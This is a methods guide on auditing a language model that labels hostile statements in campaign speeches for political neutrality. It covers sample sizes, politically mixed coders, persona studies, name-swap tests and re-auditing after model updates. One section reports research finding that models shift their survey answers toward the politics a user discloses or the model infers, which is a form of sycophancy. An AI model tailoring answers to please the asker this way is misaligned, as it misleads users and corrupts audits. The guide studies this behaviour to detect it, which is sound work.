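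## How to audit a model for political neutrality

Suppose an election commission wants a language model to count hostile statements in campaign speeches, so that it can publish each party's share. A research team could audit the model for this use in eight steps:

1. State what the model is for and which definition of neutrality it has to meet.
2. Draw a random sample of statements from each party.
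3. Have people of differing politics code the sample without seeing party names.
4. Compare the model's errors by party and by direction.
5. Swap the party names and count the labels that change.
6. Repeat the comparison with other prompts and other models.
7. Repeat the audit after each model update.
8. Publish the results.

Before seeing any results, the team should decide how large a gap between parties it will accept. Here it might require the false positive rates of any two parties to differ by less than five percentage points. If a fifth of all statements are hostile, a five-point difference moves a party's published share by four points, which could easily change the order of the parties. An audit of debate summaries would instead check whether a reader can reconstruct each speaker's position, and an audit of a voter chatbot would compare its answers with the parties' own statements.

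### How many statements to code

Suppose the model wrongly labels 5% of party A's harmless statements hostile and 10% of party B's. By convention, the sample should be large enough to detect a real difference 80% of the time (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. *Statistical primer* gives a standard formula for the number needed from each party:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

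Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives (0.73 + 0.31)² / 0.0025, or about 430. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives 433 patients per group for a surgical trial with the same two percentages.

Only harmless statements count towards the 430, because a hostile statement can't be a false positive. If a fifth of the statements are hostile, the team has to code about 540 from each party.

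Most validation sets are much smaller because researchers designed them to check overall performance. *Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends at least 50 to 100 labelled texts before a project starts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator, needs 100 to 150 texts under its stricter setting. Samples of that size can reveal that a model flags half of all harmless statements, but they will usually miss a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%.

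| Statements per party | Harmless ones | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 13% |
| 150 | 120 | 31% |
| 250 | 200 | 48% |
| 540 | 432 | 80% |

A validation set of 300 statements has a 31% chance of revealing the problem if it covers two parties equally, and a 13% chance if it covers six.

When the sample mirrors the full collection, the audit's estimates are least reliable for small parties. A party that made 4% of the statements contributes 20 to a sample of 500, and perhaps 16 of those are harmless. Even if the model's false positive rate for that party is 10%, there is about a 19% chance that it will make no false positives on those 16 statements, and the audit will then show a rate of zero. Taking more statements from the large parties doesn't solve this. Even if the team knew that a large party's rate was exactly 5%, it would need about 185 harmless statements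 from the small party to detect a rate of 10%.

When a party has made few statements, the team can code most of them. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) uses a correction for finite collections, n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), where n₀ is the uncorrected sample size and N is the size of the collection. If each party made only 500 harmless statements, the required sample falls from about 430 to about 230. With this correction, the result describes the model's errors on those statements only, so it doesn't show how the model will label next year's.

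Several other demands push the numbers up:

- Detecting a difference between 5% and 7.5% takes about 1,470 harmless statements per party.
- Detecting a difference in recall between 90% and 80% takes about 200 hostile statements per party, or 1,000 statements in all if a fifth are hostile.
- Six parties form 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level produces at least one false alarm more than a third of the time. A simple correction for this raises the requirement from 540 statements per party to about 990.

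Statements from the same speech also tend to resemble each other, so 540 statements from 30 speeches contain less information than 540 from separate speeches. Coding on this scale is expensive but possible. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) checked its labels against 3,000 hand-coded messages, although it tested whether a model could recognize political messages, not whether the model treated parties equally.

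### Coders with differing politics

At least one left-leaning and one right-leaning person should code every statement, using the same codebook and without seeing party names or the model's labels. The team should keep both sets of labels and calculate the model's errors against each. If party B's false positive rate is too high against the left-leaning coders' labels but not against the right-leaning coders', the coders disagree about what counts as hostile, and the team should settle that disagreement before judging the model.

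In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post hate speech (a correlation of about 0.14). Ideology was more strongly associated with whether they labelled a post speculation. Only 34 crowd workers labelled the posts, so a few unusual people could have produced these patterns.

A politically mixed panel is hard to recruit, and some researchers have tried to simulate one. *Embracing Dialectic Intersubjectivity* (Kang, Thorson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score how positively 242 Fox News and 242 MSNBC transcripts from the 2020 campaign portrayed Joe Biden and Donald Trump, on a scale from −2 to 2. The model scored them separately with no persona, as a Democrat and as a Republican. Trump's average score on Fox News was 0.37 with no persona, −0.03 with the Democratic persona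 and 1.17 with the Republican persona.

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.07 between the Democrat and Republican personas. The model without a persona agreed much more with the Democrat persona (0.73) than with the Republican one (0.36). Kang and colleagues read this as support for earlier findings of a liberal bias, but it could also mean that the Republican persona was more exaggerated.

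No real Democrats or Republicans coded the transcripts, so the study can't show which explanation is right or whether either persona resembles the voters it represents. The personas also differed in more than party. The Democrat was a Black woman in her 20s with a college degree, and the Republican was a white man in his 50s with a high school degree. Any of these differences could have changed the scores.

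Personas can also create unequal error that overall accuracy hides. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave models hundreds of personas from the political extremes. On a general hate speech test, the personas barely changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. On hateful posts about political groups, however, it protected its own side:

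| Target of the hateful posts | Share found with left-wing personas | Share found with right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

Real partisans may well do the same, but the study had no human panel for comparison. On the general test, personas on the libertarian left labelled the most text as hate speech, whereas in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* annotators on the right used the label more. The texts were different, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to assume that a persona errs in the same direction as the people it imitates.

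Studies that compare personas with real groups have had discouraging results. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models with profiles that specified gender, age, race or education, but not politics. Adding a profile tended to move the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) included annotators' politics in two of its five tasks, rating toxic comments and judging sentiment. On the toxic comments, telling the model Mistral an annotator's political affiliation and LGBTQ status raised its agreement with human labels from 0.28 to 0.32 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), but a full profile of eight attributes was not the best choice for any model.

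Partisan personas are therefore a poor replacement for a mixed panel, but they could still save the panel some work. If a Democrat and a Republican persona give a statement different labels, panelists from both parties should probably review it. The team would also need to send the panel a random sample of the statements to which the personas gave the same label, because both may be wrong.

### Errors by party and direction

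Using the human labels, the team can build a confusion matrix for each party and calculate recall, the false positive rate and the difference between the measured and true shares. For stance labels, it should count positive statements labelled negative separately from negative statements labelled positive, because a party's score shifts only if one error is more common than the other.

A finding of "no significant difference" between parties isn't enough for a model to pass. Suppose the team will accept a gap of up to five percentage points, and the model wrongly flags 5% of harmless statements from each party in the test. With 430 harmless statements per party, the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends about three points either side of zero, which rules out a five-point gap. With 40 per party, it extends almost ten points either side, so the true gap could be nearly twice the team's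 limit.

If the model fails, the commission may not have to abandon it. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) can use the same human labels to correct the published totals, but it can't correct the model's labels on individual statements.

### Swapped names and mirrored statements

For a swap test, the team attributes each statement to every party in turn, to an invented party and to no party. The invented party shows whether the model is reacting to a particular party or to any party name. The team should also run each version more than once. If 6% of the model's labels change when the team repeats the same prompt and 9% change when it swaps the name, the name accounts for only about three percentage points.

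The direction of the changes matters more than their number. In the Spanish experiment by Yeste and colleagues, adding Santiago Abascal's name made 25% of the model's reactions less supportive and 10% more supportive. Reporting only that 35% of reactions changed would have hidden the lean against Abascal.

Some swaps attribute statements to politicians who would not make them. For example, a post that defends the government's record makes little sense under an opposition leader's name. A simple keyword check flagged 46% of the Spanish posts as implausible for at least one of the three leaders. The drop in support was largest for implausible pairings, perhaps because the model reacted to the contradiction rather than to the leader. Auditors should report plausible and implausible swaps separately.

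Yeste and colleagues also checked beforehand that the model could identify the leaders. It named each leader's party correctly in all 20 attempts and never claimed to recognize the invented names. Without such a check, a model may pass a swap test on a new or regional party only because it has no information about that party, then fail after an update adds that information.

A swap test detects reliance on names but leaves the speaker's style unchanged, so it wouldn't have caught the models that took Green politicians' sarcasm about migrants literally. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites another example, a study by Lerner and Yvon in which models translated European Parliament speeches by the traditional parties of the left and right better than those by the radical left, the far right and the Greens. Finding gaps like these requires comparing errors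 on each party's real speeches.

Some audits use mirrored statements, such as "Trade unions are wrecking this country" and "Big corporations are wrecking this country". Labeling only one of them hostile suggests bias if the two are equivalent, but mirrored statements rarely are. "Deport illegal immigrants" has no natural left-wing counterpart, and there may be good reason for a codebook to treat an attack on an ethnic minority differently from an attack on bankers. A pair is useful only if both the left-wing and right-wing members of the human panel give the two statements the same label. Even then, it shows how the model treats invented sentences, which may not resemble what the parties say.

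### Other prompts and other models

Prompt stability scoring measures how often rewording a prompt changes the labels, but auditors also need to know whether rewording changes the gap between parties. The team should repeat the whole party comparison with several reasonable prompts and at least one other model. If party B's false positive rate is five points above party A's with one prompt and five points below it with another, the published ranking depends on the choice of prompt.

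Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models can share an error. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, all 12 combinations of model and prompt understated the share of tweets opposing abortion by 14 to 43 percentage points. Human experts aren't fully independent of the models either. According to *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, experts and models associated the same topics with the same political sides when they labelled news articles.

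### When the model guesses who is asking

A prompt can also reveal something about the auditor. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and the Political Compass Test. The questions stayed the same, but some prompts began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

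The researchers compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans on the 500 survey questions that most divided Americans along party lines.

| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of the above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

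All six models moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when a conservative asked the questions. The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between the models' answers and the public's. This asymmetry is partly a ceiling effect, because models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason, which is that the models already assume the asker leans left. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker's identity wasn't stated, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unnamed asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

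The evidence that the models answer as if to a left-leaning auditor is mixed, though. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed the unnamed asker at 3.9, almost in the middle. Their answers barely changed when the asker was a student, a retiree or "an ordinary American". Flattery of academics therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the models lean left when the asker's identity isn't stated.

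The models may also have taken the opening sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this fully explains the shift, partly because the models that started furthest left moved furthest right. But that would also happen if all the models followed the instruction and ended up in roughly the same place.

The study asked models for their views, so it doesn't show that labels shift in the same way. A model coding speech works from a text and a codebook, so it has less room to fit its answer to the user. "We want fewer immigrants" is against immigration whoever asks. Labels are more likely to shift when a statement is vague or when the prompt hints at the expected result, such as "This is for a study of far-right hate speech." Auditors can easily test this by adding the two partisan sentences to the coding prompt and counting the labels that change.

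The finding applies more directly to voter chatbots, whose users often disclose their politics. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests models when the user discloses a political identity, an opinion on the issue, both, or neither. An audit could use the same four conditions to check whether a chatbot's description of a party changes with what the user discloses.

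### After a model update

An audit applies to only one version of a model, so the team has to repeat it when the model changes. Repeating it takes far less work because the team can reuse the human labels. The team runs the old and new versions on the same statements and first checks the ones that the two versions label differently. The new version may make fewer errors overall but more on one party's statements, so the team also has to repeat the comparison by party.

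The audit team should keep part of the sample unpublished so that developers can't train a model on the answers. It also needs new statements for each election, since parties adopt new slogans and new parties appear. If a company can change its model without notice, the team should run a small fixed set of statements every week and do a full audit when the labels start to differ.

### What reviewers and users need to know

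A journal reviewer has to be able to check the whole procedure. This requires the codebook, every prompt the team tried, the model version and settings, each statement's chance of selection, the coders' politics, each coder's labels, and the errors for each party with confidence intervals. *Two Wrongs, No Right* sets a lower minimum: the prompt, the validation sample, how common the main label is, and whether the model's predictions change that figure materially.

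People who use a public tool won't read the audit report, so the tool should present the main facts where they will see them. If a page labels a politician's statement "hostile", it should state that a model chose the label, explain what the label means and show where to read the full speech. The page should also give the date of the last audit, state whether the model has changed since and offer a way to report a mistake. A voter chatbot should disclose which sources it uses and whether its answers change when users mention their politics.

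For voters, the most useful error figure is how often the model's label is correct for each party. Suppose the model finds 90% of hostile statements from both parties, a fifth of each party's statements are hostile, and the false positive rates are 5% for party A and 10% for party B. The model's overall accuracy is 92%, but a voter can learn little from that figure about whether a particular label is correct. A better notice would read: "When this tool marks a statement as hostile, it is right about eight times in ten for party A and about seven times in ten for party B."
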